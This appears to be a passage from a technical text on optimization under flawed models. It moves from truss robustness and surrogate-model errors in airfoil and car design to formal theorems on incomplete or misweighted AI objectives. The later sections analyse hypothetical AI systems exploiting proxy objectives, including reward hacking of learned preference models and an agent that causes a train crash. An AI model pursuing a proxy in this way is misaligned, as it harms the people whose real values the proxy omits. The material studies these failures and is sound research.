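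In the second example, a bracket-like arm extends from a wall, and the optimizer could choose from 2,040 possible bars. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski scaled compliance so that the best design had a value of 1 under the main load. A stray load only 0.5 percent as large, applied at a badly chosen joint, gave a compliance of more than 8.4. Dividing compliance by force shows that the stray load would move its joint about 1,700 times as far as the main load moves its own. Compliance rises with the square of the load, so a stray load of 10 percent would give a compliance 400 times higher, or about 3,360. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998) report this larger figure for the same arm in *Robust Convex Optimization*. The calculation assumes small movements, so no real arm would behave this way, but the figures show that the arm is practically a loose mechanism.

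### Designing for the worst load in a set

To fix this, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski replaced the single load with a set M containing the main load and all small stray loads at the chosen joints. If tᵢ is the volume of bar i, V the total volume, and c(t, f) the compliance of truss t under load f, the robust problem is:

- minimize the largest value of c(t, f) over all loads f in M
- subject to t₁ + t₂ + … = V, with no tᵢ below zero

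The set M contains infinitely many loads, so a computer cannot check them one by one. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski therefore gave M the shape of an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere. In the six-joint example, a load consists of a horizontal and a vertical force at each of the four free joints, so eight numbers describe it. The ellipsoid extends as far as the main load in one of these eight dimensions and a tenth as far in the other seven. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski proved that checking the worst case over such a set is equivalent to checking a single condition on the truss's stiffness, which existing algorithms can handle efficiently.

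Unlike multipoint airfoil design, this method covers every load in the set, not just a sample. It does not protect the truss against loads outside the set. The compliance calculation is linear, so it also does not account for buckling.

The robust six-joint truss has three extra bars, which use about 3.5 percent of the material. Its compliance under the main load is 16.148, or 0.9 percent higher than before, and its worst compliance over the whole set is 17.400 instead of infinite. Making the arm robust raised its compliance under the main load by only 0.24 percent. Under stray loads up to a tenth of the main load, its compliance was at most 1.03 according to the 1997 paper and 1.003 according to the 1998 one.

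The optimization had removed nearly all resistance to stray loads for less than a 1 percent improvement in the objective. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski suggest a general reason. Practical problems often have a large set of nearly optimal solutions, and ordinary optimization normally ends at the edge of that set, where a slight change in the data can make the solution very bad. Stigler's diet was also at such an edge. The robust method selects a solution from further inside the set.

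But robustness sometimes reduces performance more than this. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski also designed six trusses shaped like pyramids with the tops cut off, with three, four or five joints at the top. Three of the trusses had to resist one twisting load, made up of nearly horizontal forces at all the top joints. The others had to resist the same forces one at a time. The robust versions had to withstand a larger set of loads, including stray loads up to 30 percent as large as the listed ones. In each row of the table, 1 is the best possible compliance under the listed loads.

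| Top joints | Listed loads | Ordinary design, worst load in the larger set | Robust design, listed loads | Robust design, worst load in the larger set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | one | 67.8 | 1.003 | 1.003 |
| 4 | one | 109.9 | 1.003 | 1.003 |
| 5 | one | 24.6 | 1.002 | 1.002 |
| 3 | several | 1.27 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 4 | several | 37.7 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| 5 | several | 1.69 | 1.56 | 1.56 |

For the trusses with one listed load, the ordinary and robust designs use the same bars. They differ mainly in how much material goes into the horizontal bars at the top. In the three-joint truss, these bars have 0.0012 percent of the material in the ordinary design and 0.1 percent in the robust one. The optimizer kept them only because the load included a vertical component, a thousandth of the horizontal one. With a purely horizontal load, the bars would have disappeared and the truss would have been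 completely unstable.

With several listed loads, the ordinary design already has to resist forces in more than one direction, which usually makes it less fragile. Making it robust then increases compliance under the listed loads by more, between 9 and 56 percent. In the last row, accepting 56 percent more compliance under those loads improves the worst case by only about 8 percent, which few designers would want. This is partly because the larger set of loads for these trusses also includes combinations of the listed loads, which the ordinary design never had to carry. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski found it hard to say which approach was better here. They proposed a compromise in which the designer finds the best achievable worst case, allows it to get worse by perhaps 10 percent, and then minimizes compliance under the listed loads within that limit.

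### Joints in the wrong place

Misplaced joints can cause the same kind of failure as stray loads. Jalalpour, Igusa and Guest (2011), in *Optimal Design of Trusses With Geometric Imperfections*, optimized a truss to carry a horizontal push at one end. With perfectly placed joints, the best design was four bars end to end in a straight line. If any joint is even slightly out of line, the chain folds up. Peek and Triantafyllidis's finding that misplaced joints have a weak effect does not apply here, because this truss is not stable as a whole.

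Guest and Igusa showed in 2008 that small random errors in joint position have the same effect on the calculation as random forces. An optimizer can therefore handle an imperfect shape much as it handles stray loads. Jalalpour and colleagues extended the method to include part of the effect of buckling, and minimized the average compliance when one joint was randomly out of place.

When the typical error was 10 percent of a bar's length, the optimizer added braces around that joint. At 20 percent, it added braces throughout the truss. When the load pulled instead of pushing, the best design was again a straight line, because tension pulls a misplaced joint back into place. Some bracing returned when the pull was reduced to a half or a third, because a weaker pull straightens the bars less. The optimizer therefore added braces only where the imperfection would have mattered. Errors of 10 or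 20 percent are far larger than a competent workshop would make, so these designs don't show how much bracing a real truss needs.

### Optimized structures that tolerate flaws

Optimization does not always increase imperfection sensitivity. In their textbook *Stability and Optimization of Structures*, Ohsaki and Ikeda (2007) warn that optimized structures "often" become more sensitive, and call it ironic that attempts to improve performance produce dangerous structures. But they also present an optimized truss dome that is less sensitive than a non-optimal one, and encourage readers to use optimization with confidence once they understand buckling. The dome is a single counterexample, so it doesn't show how common such designs are. Whether the load drops after buckling depends on constants like a and b above, and a design change that raises the buckling load can increase or decrease these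 constants.

A designer who wants to control those constants has to include them in the optimization problem. Ferrari and Sigmund explain that requiring the perfect structure not to buckle below a certain load raises the load limit but gives no rigorous control over what happens after buckling or over sensitivity to flaws. When they added limits on the constants, keeping a close to zero and b above a chosen positive value, the optimized trusses and frames became less sensitive to flaws. The calculation needs an accurate model of how beams deform, because a poor one can give b the wrong sign. For a simple column with b = P₀/4 in their notation, one common model gave about −0.89P₀.

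Another approach is to simulate many imperfect structures and optimize the results. Liu, Xiao and Cirak (2025), in *Bayesian buckling load optimisation for structures with geometric uncertainties*, did this for a star-shaped dome by varying the thickness of its bars. For each design they calculated the buckling load with many random flaws, then maximized

αm/m* − (1 − α)s/s*

where m is the average buckling load, s is its standard deviation, m* and s* are fixed values that put the two on a common scale, and α sets their relative importance. Compared with a dome optimized only for average buckling load, the dome optimized for both had 49 percent of the spread but only 65 percent of the average.

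The steadier dome is not obviously safer. When both domes are compared at the same number of standard deviations below their average buckling loads, the steadier one is stronger only if the flaws are so bad that the other has lost about 70 percent of its average load. A different α would give a different balance, but rewarding low variation for its own sake is as risky here as it is for airfoils, because safety depends on how low the load can fall.

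The load at which a thin cylindrical shell buckles under compression is sensitive to flaws in the shell. Designers usually deal with this by assuming that a real shell will carry only a small fraction of the calculated load, or by adding closely spaced stiffeners. Ning (2015) argues that the resulting shells are either too heavy or very expensive, and still sensitive to flaws. In *Imperfection-insensitive axially loaded thin cylindrical shells*, Ning and Pellegrino replaced the circular cross-section with a smooth wavy one, which they found using an evolutionary algorithm that repeatedly varies and selects designs. They calculated the buckling load of each candidate with a perfect shape and with flaws, and searched for the design whose lowest buckling load was highest.

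An optimizer with this objective gains nothing from a high buckling load that a small flaw would destroy. The calculation modeled flaws shaped like the shell's buckling mode, so real flaws of other shapes could still have lowered the buckling load. To check this, in *Experiments on imperfection insensitive axially loaded cylindrical shells*, Ning and Pellegrino built wavy shells from composite material, measured their actual imperfections and compressed them. The tests confirmed that the shells were insensitive to imperfections. They were also more efficient for their mass than a perfect circular cylinder, so in this case tolerating flaws did not require a heavier structure.

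## Optimizing against an imperfect simulator

The designer of a dome that buckles early optimized for strength, but the strength calculation left out the dome's flaws. Robust methods help when the designer knows what is missing and can describe its range. Often, though, the error is in the simulator itself, and nobody knows which designs it affects most. An optimizer then tends to select designs whose performance the simulator overestimates.

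### The optimizer's curse

This happens even if the simulator is right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied people who estimate the value of several options and pick the one with the highest estimate. Let v be an option's true value and e its estimate, and suppose the error e − v averages zero for every option. Call the option with the highest estimate a, and the truly best option b. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that a's estimate is too high on average, or at best correct:

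e(a) − v(a) ≥ e(a) − v(b) ≥ e(b) − v(b)

The first step holds because no option is worth more than b, and the second because no estimate is higher than a's. Option b is the same whatever the estimates are, so its error averages zero. The error for a must therefore average zero or more.

The size of the overestimate depends on how many options there are. Suppose n designs are equally good, and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. If F(x) is the probability that one error is below x, the probability that all n are below x is F(x)ⁿ. The largest error therefore averages

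∫ x n F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ f(x) dx

where f is the normal density. Smith and Winkler list the values up to n = 10, and the same formula gives the last two:

| Number of designs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overestimate of the best-looking one | 0 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

If a simulator's drag errors had a standard deviation of 2 counts, the airfoil with the lowest simulated drag among 1,000 equally good ones would seem to have about 6.5 counts less drag than it actually had.

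The overestimate is smaller when the options really differ in value. For three options worth −1, 0 and 1, it averages 0.54, and the best option has the highest estimate 73 percent of the time. For options worth −2, 0 and 2, the figures are 0.21 and 92 percent. These figures come from *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), which fixed a simulation mistake that had made the original overestimates much too small. Errors that all the options share also matter less. A solver that underestimates every airfoil's drag by 10 counts still ranks the airfoils correctly.

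The curse differs from the shared-budget problem, where the optimizer raised x by taking resources from y, so that y really fell to zero. If 1,000 designs are equally good, the one that looks best is as good as any other, but it will probably perform worse than estimated. The overestimate also grows slowly, roughly doubling as the number of designs rises from 10 to 1,000.

Real losses become likely when the simulator is less accurate for some designs than for others. Suppose the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 1 for 10 designs and 5 for another 10. If all 20 designs are equally good, the one the simulator rates highest comes from the second group about 99 percent of the time. If the designs in the second group are all 3 units worse, one of them still ranks first more than 80 percent of the time.

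Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the decision maker expected beforehand. If true values vary around an average m with variance s², and an estimate e has error variance r², then with normal distributions the corrected estimate is

m + (e − m) × s²/(s² + r²)

An estimate with a large error variance moves most of the way back to m. Ben-Haim objects that the designer needs a source for these probabilities.

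### Stiffness that exists only in the model

Topology optimization decides where in a region to put material. In a simple version, the program divides the region into small squares, called elements, and makes each one solid or empty to get the stiffest structure from a fixed amount of material. Without a safeguard, it may fill parts of the structure with a checkerboard of solid and empty squares. SIMULIA's *Settings of the Mesh Filter*, part of a manual for commercial optimization software, shows this in a bending beam and explains that the design is invalid because the checkerboard is a numerical instability, which comes from the calculation and not the physics.

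The error comes from the way the simplest elements deform. The program calculates movement only at the four corners of each square and fills in the rest with a simple formula. Two solid squares that share only a corner can therefore pass force to each other in the model through that single point. When the whole checkerboard is stretched evenly, the forces from the two solid squares at each corner cancel, so every solid square stretches just as it would in a solid plate. Since half the squares are solid, the calculated stiffness is exactly half that of a solid plate in every direction.

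No real arrangement of half the material can be stiffer in any direction than the simulated checkerboard. Parallel strips match its calculated stiffness when pulled lengthwise, but have no stiffness across. A real checkerboard would have to carry its load through points of zero width. The designer was right to ask for stiffness, but the optimizer increased the calculated stiffness by making the real structure less stiff.

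Smaller squares don't help, because the calculation gives one half for squares of any size. The program can therefore produce a finer checkerboard. Dividing each square of the finished design into many elements would reveal the problem, since the material near the corners could then deform.

The usual remedy is a filter. The program decides where to add material by calculating how much each element's material contributes to stiffness, and the filter averages this figure over neighboring elements. A solid element then no longer appears much more valuable than the empty one beside it. Bourdin, in *Filters*, describes this as a heuristic and proposes applying the filter in the equations for the balance of forces instead. He proves that, with this version, an optimal design exists and the results converge as the elements get smaller. But a filter targets a pattern that engineers have already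 recognized as false, so it doesn't protect against errors that nobody has noticed.

### One airfoil problem, two flow solvers

*To CFD or Not to CFD?*, by Adler, Gray and Martins, reports more than 500 airfoil optimizations using two flow solvers that omit different effects. XFOIL models how the smooth layer of air near the surface becomes turbulent but cannot model shock waves. ADflow models shock waves but treats this layer as turbulent from the front edge. Each optimization minimized drag at a single flight condition with a lift coefficient of 0.5, under the same limits on cross-sectional area, nose shape and thickness.

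Adler and colleagues first held the speed at Mach 0.3 and varied the Reynolds number, which rises with an aircraft's size and speed. When they analyzed all the airfoils with XFOIL, those designed with XFOIL had 20 to 25 counts less drag than those designed with ADflow throughout the range. This comparison favors XFOIL's designs, because the same program produced and evaluated them. Above a Reynolds number of 10 million, typical of large airliners, XFOIL's designs became implausibly thick, with the thickest point far back, because this shape kept the calculated flow smooth farther along the surface. Adler and colleagues expect that real air would separate from such shapes, adding drag that XFOIL doesn't predict. Drela's program had produced an airfoil too thin to build, so the direction of the error depends on the problem and the simulator.

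They then varied the speed from Mach 0.1 to 0.8 and used ADflow to check the designs. XFOIL's airfoils performed well up to about Mach 0.65. At higher speeds they developed strong shocks, and at Mach 0.8 they had more than four times the drag of ADflow's airfoils. XFOIL had produced similar shapes at every speed because it could not calculate the drag from shocks. The shocks were probably a side effect of shapes that kept the air accelerating over much of the surface to delay turbulence. Nothing suggests that stronger shocks improved XFOIL's score.

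XFOIL also has a purely numerical fault. It divides the surface into short panels, and the calculated drag dips slightly each time the transition point, where turbulence starts, crosses a panel. Two optimizations that began with the same airfoil, one tilted at 4 degrees and the other at 5, ended in different dips and produced different shapes. The false gain is tiny, because the dips are less than one drag count deep, but they can stop a search that follows the gradient. Using 284 panels instead of 140 moved the dips closer together.

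### What goes into a surrogate

An accurate simulation can take hours or days, so engineers often optimize with a surrogate model, a faster approximation of it. Nagawkar, Ren and colleagues describe two types in *Single- and Multipoint Aerodynamic Shape Optimization Using Multifidelity Models and Manifold Mapping*. A data-fit surrogate, such as a neural network, is trained on a sample of accurate results. A multifidelity model starts with a simpler physical simulation and corrects it using a few accurate ones.

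A network is trained on shapes and operating conditions, paired with the solver's results. For example, *CANTO* (2026) used a network trained on 400 simulations of simplified car bodies, with 100 more held back for validation and testing. Each simulation divided the air into about 22 million cells and ran for 133,333 time steps. A trained network can use far less processor time than the solver. For another set of car shapes, Fazliani and colleagues reported about 90 processor-hours for one simulation and 0.02 for one prediction.

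Engineers normally test a network on designs set aside from the collection used to train it, but an optimizer doesn't draw its designs from that collection. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) explains that the optimizer tends to select designs that are rare or absent in the training data when the network's errors make them look better than they are. The same problem arises when a language model is trained to maximize the score from a network that predicts human judgments.

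Lei, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and efficient steady CFD from surrogate predictions through Newton–Krylov correction*, measured how far optimizers move from the training data. They had 28,589 airfoils for training and validation, and collected 3,409 more that optimizers had tried during real design tasks. For each airfoil, they calculated the average distance between its surface and those of the five most similar training airfoils. The median distance was about 35 times greater for the optimizers' airfoils than for a random validation set. Of the optimizers' airfoils, 98.1 percent had distances above the training set's 95th percentile, compared with 10.2 percent of the validation set.

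### Errors at the optimum

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Data-Based Method for Fast and Reliable Shape Optimization*, tested how much this matters. They started with the RAE 2822 and two thinner versions of it, and minimized average drag at six speeds from Mach 0.71 to 0.76. Their data covered 1,420 airfoils. They trained the network on 82 percent of the simulated flows and kept the rest for testing, where its predictions of average drag were off by only about 1 count. They optimized each airfoil five times using the network's predictions, and another five times using a pessimistic estimate that added a margin for uncertainty. Then they simulated the designs that the network ranked best. The table gives average drag reductions in counts:

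| Case | Plain: predicted | Plain: actual | Pessimistic: predicted | Pessimistic: actual | Optimizing with the solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 22.6 | 12.7 | 33.2 | 26.9 | 33.5 |
| A2 | 19.8 | 16.0 | 20.9 | 22.7 | 23.4 |
| A3 | 92.9 | 65.4 | 91.6 | 87.5 | 91.5 |

The optimizer's curse can explain only part of this. Each run tried about 1,660 airfoils. If the prediction errors had been independent, normal and as small as in the test data, the best-looking airfoil would have been overrated by about 4 counts. That matches A2, but the gap was 10 counts in A1 and 27.5 in A3. The network must have been much less accurate where the search ended than on the test data. Yang and colleagues also found that predicted drag could keep improving during optimization while actual drag got worse.

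Fazliani and colleagues found a smaller error when maximizing an airfoil's lift-to-drag ratio. After refinement, four search methods reached nearly the same airfoil, for which the network predicted a ratio of about 360. XFOIL gave about 327 for all four, so the error came from the network rather than any one search method. On a version of Drela's problem with six lift coefficients, the network's drag figures for the four best designs were within 0.5 percent of XFOIL's. Searching with a surrogate therefore does not always lead to designs where the surrogate is badly wrong.

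Their car task went much worse. All the search methods found nearly the same car, with a drag coefficient of about 0.065 and almost no clearance under the rear. Thirteen of its 20 shape parameters were at their limits. Fazliani and colleagues had no simulator to check the result, but they blame the network, partly because even more parameters hit their limits when the limits were tightened. Some of the drag reduction may instead come from the drag formula, which kept the original reference area even though the optimizer could shrink the whole car to 80 percent of its size. Shrinking a car that much lowers the calculated coefficient by roughly 36 percent even in a perfect simulation.

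For an aircraft whose body blends into its wings, the optimizer found a very short, wide-bodied shape with about a seventh of the reference design's predicted drag, which Fazliani and colleagues consider physically implausible. When they required a longer wingspan relative to the wing's area, the optimizer found another false optimum. The predicted drag roughly doubled but was still unrealistically low, and the parameters had moved to a different set of limits.

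### Safeguards

Running the accurate solver during the search, not just on the finished design, can repair the design as well as reveal the error. Nagawkar and colleagues ran it once per step, used the result to correct a simpler simulation, and optimized the corrected version to get the next design. On one airfoil, this method reduced drag by 83.2 counts, compared with 83.4 when they used the accurate solver throughout, and was about eight times faster. On another, in a frictionless flow, it reduced drag by 410.8 counts instead of 425.9 and saved little time.

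Lei and colleagues used the network's prediction of the whole flow as a starting guess, which the solver improved in up to six steps. For the final designs in two airfoil optimizations, this cut the gap between the estimated and fully simulated drag from 11.8 counts to 1.7 in one and from 10.0 to 0.4 in the other. Evaluating 32 designs took 70 seconds instead of 1,080, although the faster method also used a graphics processor.

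It may be enough to run the solver only when the network's prediction is uncertain. *Knowledge-Constrained Shape Optimization with a Mixture-of-Experts Neural Operator for High-Confidence Design* (2026) did this for an SUV. The gap between prediction and simulation fell from 2.78 to 1.25 percent, and the drag reduction confirmed by simulation rose from 4.36 to 7.96 percent. On a family of sedans missing from its training data, the network's average error was 14.9 percent, and its predictions were much worse than guessing the average drag for every car. Adapting the network to that family reduced the error to 1.84 percent.

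Another safeguard is to keep the search close to the data. The glider study measured each wing's distance from its 20 nearest neighbors in the training data and rejected wings beyond a fixed threshold. *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* (2026) optimizes an aircraft's shape and its maneuvers together, so it requires the network to be reliable at every point the maneuvers pass through. Such limits also exclude unfamiliar designs that really are better, and the optimizer may still choose designs right at the limit. Fazliani and colleagues required a confidence score above 0.90 in the lift-to-drag task, and they attribute the 9 percent error there partly to the best airfoil being near the edge of the region the network could handle.

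The pessimistic estimate in the study by Yang and colleagues replaces the predicted drag μ(x) with

μ(x) + wσ(x)

where σ(x) is the network's estimate of its own uncertainty and w sets the margin. This has the same form as robust design for varying speeds, but the variation comes from the network's lack of knowledge. In A3, it raised the actual drag reduction from 65.4 to 87.5 counts, close to the result of optimizing with the solver. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2025), a review, describes a related method that searches for designs the network may overrate and trains it to give them lower scores.

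A pessimistic estimate helps only if σ(x) is large where the network is wrong. The network's 90 percent intervals contained the true value for 89.5 percent of the test cases, but those cases came from the same collection as the training data. According to the glider study, uncertainty estimates from deep networks are less reliable for unfamiliar data, which is where they matter most in optimization. Results still improved in all three of Yang and colleagues' cases, which suggests that an imperfect estimate can be useful.

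These safeguards protect against differences between the surrogate and the solver, but not against errors in the solver. A network trained on XFOIL's results would miss the drag from shocks no matter how close the search stayed to its training data.

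## Conditions under which an incomplete AI objective causes loss

Much of the theory about AI objectives concerns qualities that the designer left out, rather than ones that a flawed simulator measures wrongly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem showed that if the omitted qualities compete with the measured ones for a scarce resource, full optimization drives the omitted ones to their minimum. Whether people lose overall depends on how low that minimum is, what they got in exchange and how well off they were at the start.

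### A recommender that improves and then gets worse

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's content recommender affects advertising revenue (a), engagement quality (b), diversity (c) and community well-being (d). None can be negative, and their squares can sum to at most 100. True utility is a + b + c + d, which reaches its maximum of 20 when all four equal 5. A system that maximizes only a + b sets a and b to √50, or about 7.07, and c and d to 0, for a utility of about 14.1.

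Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine that the system starts from a chronological or random ranking, with high diversity and well-being. If a and b start at 1 while c and d start at 7, utility changes like this:

| a and b, each | c and d, each | Proxy, a + b | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

In the last step the proxy gains only 0.14, and utility falls by almost 1.9.

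To explain the turn, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it:

sensitivity of i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

where sᵢ is the level of attribute i and C is the cost function. In this example it equals 1/(2sᵢ). At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and about 0.07 for diversity, so moving resources from diversity to revenue gains seven times as much as it loses. When all four attributes equal 5 the sensitivities are equal, and after that each move loses more than it gains. The system carries on because its objective counts only the gains.

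The same system can also leave people better off. If a and b start at 0 and c and d at 5, half the capacity is idle at first, and utility rises from 10 to 14.1. Measuring more attributes also helps. With equal weights, measuring one, two, three or all four gives a final utility of 10, 14.1, 17.3 or 20, respectively.

### When every incomplete proxy is costly

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell looked for a condition under which any incomplete proxy eventually does harm, whichever attributes it includes. They call optimization u-costly if it is certain to bring true utility down to u or lower. As before, a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, and attribute k cannot fall below its lower bound bₖ. Their Theorem 2 states that two conditions are equivalent:

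- For every number u, the set {s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u} is compact.
- For every u, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy that omits at least one attribute, and every omitted attribute k, there is a level B such that optimization is u-costly whenever bₖ < B.

A compact set includes its edges and does not stretch to infinity. Here, compactness loosely means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The theorem then implies that optimizing any incomplete proxy can make utility arbitrarily low, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

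The proof reuses the exchange argument from the first theorem. Among the possible states with utility of at least u, one has the highest proxy value, because the set is compact. If attribute k can still fall in that state, lowering it frees resources for an attribute in the proxy, which raises the proxy above the highest value it can reach with utility of at least u. An optimizer that maximizes the proxy must therefore end up with utility below u.

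Compactness is mostly an assumption that trade-offs get worse the further they go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under some technical conditions, it holds if each attribute's sensitivity falls toward zero as the attribute grows. Either diminishing returns or rising costs can produce this decline in sensitivity.

Neth gives an example without compactness, in which x + y can be at most 5 and utility is x + 2y. Each unit moved from x to y adds 1 to utility, however many have already moved, so a system that maximizes y alone does no harm. But a system that maximized x alone would lower utility by 1 with each unit it moved from y to x. Without compactness, then, the damage can depend on which attributes the designer included in the objective.

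Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present the recommender as a case of Theorem 2, but it does not quite fit because it never pushes well-being below zero. Utility ends at 14.1 no matter how low the bound is.

Another of Neth's examples does fit. The constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, utility is x + y, and the proxy is x alone. Neth sets both lower bounds at zero. Lowering the bound on y gives:

| Lowest possible y | Final x | Final utility |
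|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −5 | 4.32 | −0.68 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |

Letting y fall from 0 to −10 raises x by only 0.07. The unlimited loss in Theorem 2 comes from assuming that an omitted attribute can fall almost without limit and that every further drop frees a little more of the resource.

### Neth's balance conditions

Neth objects that the theorem describes what would happen if the lower bounds were low enough, which they may not be. With both bounds at zero, maximizing x leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a utility of 4.25. That is a loss from a starting point of (3, 3), where utility is 6, but a slight gain from (2, 2), where it is 4. Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether maximizing x is harmful or beneficial.

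Neth also objects that compactness rules out any utility function with a floor, though harm is surely possible even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. If utility can never fall below m, the set of states with utility of at least m includes every possible state. The definition of compactness ignores the lower bounds, so this set stretches to minus infinity and isn't compact. Neth's example replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^(−(x + y))), which ranks all states in the same order but stays between 0 and 1. Optimizing x leads to the same state as before, but the theorem no longer applies.

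The objection about floors is easier to answer. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof that compactness leads to loss treats each level u separately, so it still works for every level above the floor in this example. If y can fall to −10, Neth's bounded utility ends at about 0.003, close to the worst possible value. The objection about lower bounds can't be answered in a similar way, because the answer depends on where those bounds actually are.

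Neth therefore proposes two conditions that take the lower bounds as given:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every possible state with the highest true utility, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum.
- **Actual Balance:** some omitted attribute is above its minimum in the starting state, and every possible state in which that attribute is at its minimum is worse than the starting state.

Minimal Balance and the first theorem together imply that optimizing the proxy misses the best state. In the example, the best state is x = y = 3.32, with a utility of 6.64, which is 2.40 more than optimizing the proxy achieves. Actual Balance implies that people end up worse off than they began. This condition holds from (3, 3), because no possible state with y = 0 has a utility above 4.25, but it fails from (2, 2).

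Even Minimal Balance can fail for an omitted attribute that people value. Neth describes a case with the constraint 2^(x+3) + 2^y ≤ 20 and a utility of x + 2y. People want more x, but raising x uses so much of the limit of 20 that the best state has x = 0 and y = 3.58. A system that maximizes y alone reaches the same state, so omitting x causes no loss.

The Actual Balance condition comes close to assuming its conclusion. It assumes that nothing could make up for the complete loss of some omitted attribute, and the first theorem shows that the complete loss occurs. But the condition depends only on how people rank states, so it is much easier to argue about than compactness. For a university department that maximizes its publication count, the condition would hold if no number of papers could make up for their having no significance at all.

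The condition is also stricter than necessary. In the recommender example, utility starts at 16. If only diversity or only well-being fell to zero, the other three attributes could still total 17.3, so the example violates Actual Balance. But the system eliminates both, and utility falls to 14.1. It would be enough to assume that losing all the omitted attributes together is worse than the starting state.

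Like the first theorem, these results concern the long run and give no rate. Neth notes that changes outside the optimizer's control could keep an omitted attribute from reaching its minimum.

### Every attribute included, with the wrong weights

Including every attribute in the objective would avoid these problems, but it would not be enough to prevent loss. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies "tradeoff proxies", which increase with every attribute people care about but may weigh the attributes differently than people do. The paper assumes that the possible combinations of attributes form a bounded set. Under this assumption, there is a tradeoff proxy that is certain to bring true utility down to some level η if and only if some Pareto-optimal state, in which no attribute can rise unless another falls, has a utility of η or less.

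One example is an agent that runs a restaurant and cares about the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Serving as many meals as the budget allows, with no regard for satisfaction, is Pareto-optimal. Maximizing some proxy that increases with both attributes therefore leads to that state.

Neth's first example gives a sense of how wrong the weights have to be. Suppose that people value x + y but the system maximizes x + wy, again with 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 and neither variable below zero:

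| Weight w | Final x | Final y | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 0.5 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 0.25 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 0.1 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| 1/19 or less | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Halving the weight on y causes very little loss. At a quarter of the correct weight, the result is no better than the starting state (3, 3). Below about one nineteenth of the correct weight, including y in the objective makes no difference.

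The theorem covers such bad cases because it allows any increasing function as a proxy, however lopsided. A designer who knew the weights to within a factor of two would be fairly safe in this example. A tradeoff proxy never wastes resources, since it always leads to a Pareto-optimal state. Here the worst possible state is (0, 0), but no tradeoff proxy leads to a utility below 4.25. A tradeoff proxy can reach the worst state only if the set of possible combinations has an unusual shape, such as a tilted rhombus, which Cross and colleagues do not consider very natural.

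### Rare errors at the worst place

Cross and colleagues also consider an agent whose values match human values in almost every state of the world. They call its value function catastrophic if expected human value falls to the lowest possible level as the agent's optimizing power grows without limit. The definition requires this to happen for every starting distribution and every optimization method.

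In their simplest example, an agent controls two switches on a railway. People and the agent rate the four possible settings as follows, from 0 for the worst imaginable outcome to 1 for the best:

| Setting | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

The agent is right about three settings out of four, but a powerful optimizer still picks the one that causes the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no state perfect and do not value all states equally, a proxy that is wrong about a single state can be catastrophic. If people give the top score of 1 to m states and use at least three different scores, a catastrophic proxy requires m + 1 errors, because it must also be wrong about every perfect state. Otherwise, some optimizers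 could settle on a perfect state. Twenty switches have about a million settings, so if no setting is perfect, an error rate of one in a million would be enough to allow a catastrophic proxy.

Their result for continuous worlds is stronger. A state is now a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, human value f and the agent's value g are continuous functions, and each reaches both 0 and 1 somewhere. The designers' training method guarantees that

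Pr[|g(x) − f(x)| > α] < β

when they draw x from some probability density. In other words, the two functions rarely differ by more than α. Because both lie between 0 and 1, this also keeps the average error below α + β. Cross and colleagues prove that for every such f, and for any α and β above zero, a catastrophic g passes the test.

The construction copies f but trims its highest and lowest values slightly, then adds a thin spike that rises to 1 at a state where f is 0 and another that drops to 0 elsewhere. Sampling hardly ever finds the spikes if they are thin enough, and they need not be very thin when the world has many dimensions. With n = 10, a ball of radius 0.1 takes up about one part in four billion of the space, so a test on a million random states would almost certainly miss it. The neural networks trained on airfoil data had a milder version of this problem, predicting well on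 test airfoils but badly on those the optimizer reached.

The result depends on the designers' test limiting how often errors occur but not how large they can be. Suppose instead that g differed from f by at most ε in every state. Let a be the state the agent rates highest and h the state people rate highest. Then

f(a) ≥ g(a) − ε ≥ g(h) − ε ≥ f(h) − 2ε

so the agent's choice would be at most 2ε worse than the best. In *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, a plainer account of the work, Cross acknowledges that a limit on the largest error filters out the worst proxies. Cross doubts that anyone could enforce it in practice, because a change in one tiny region can break it.

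### How likely harmful proxies are

These theorems all show that a catastrophic proxy exists, but they don't show that training would produce one. Cross and colleagues stress this, calling the function with spikes not particularly natural. They expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned with human values.

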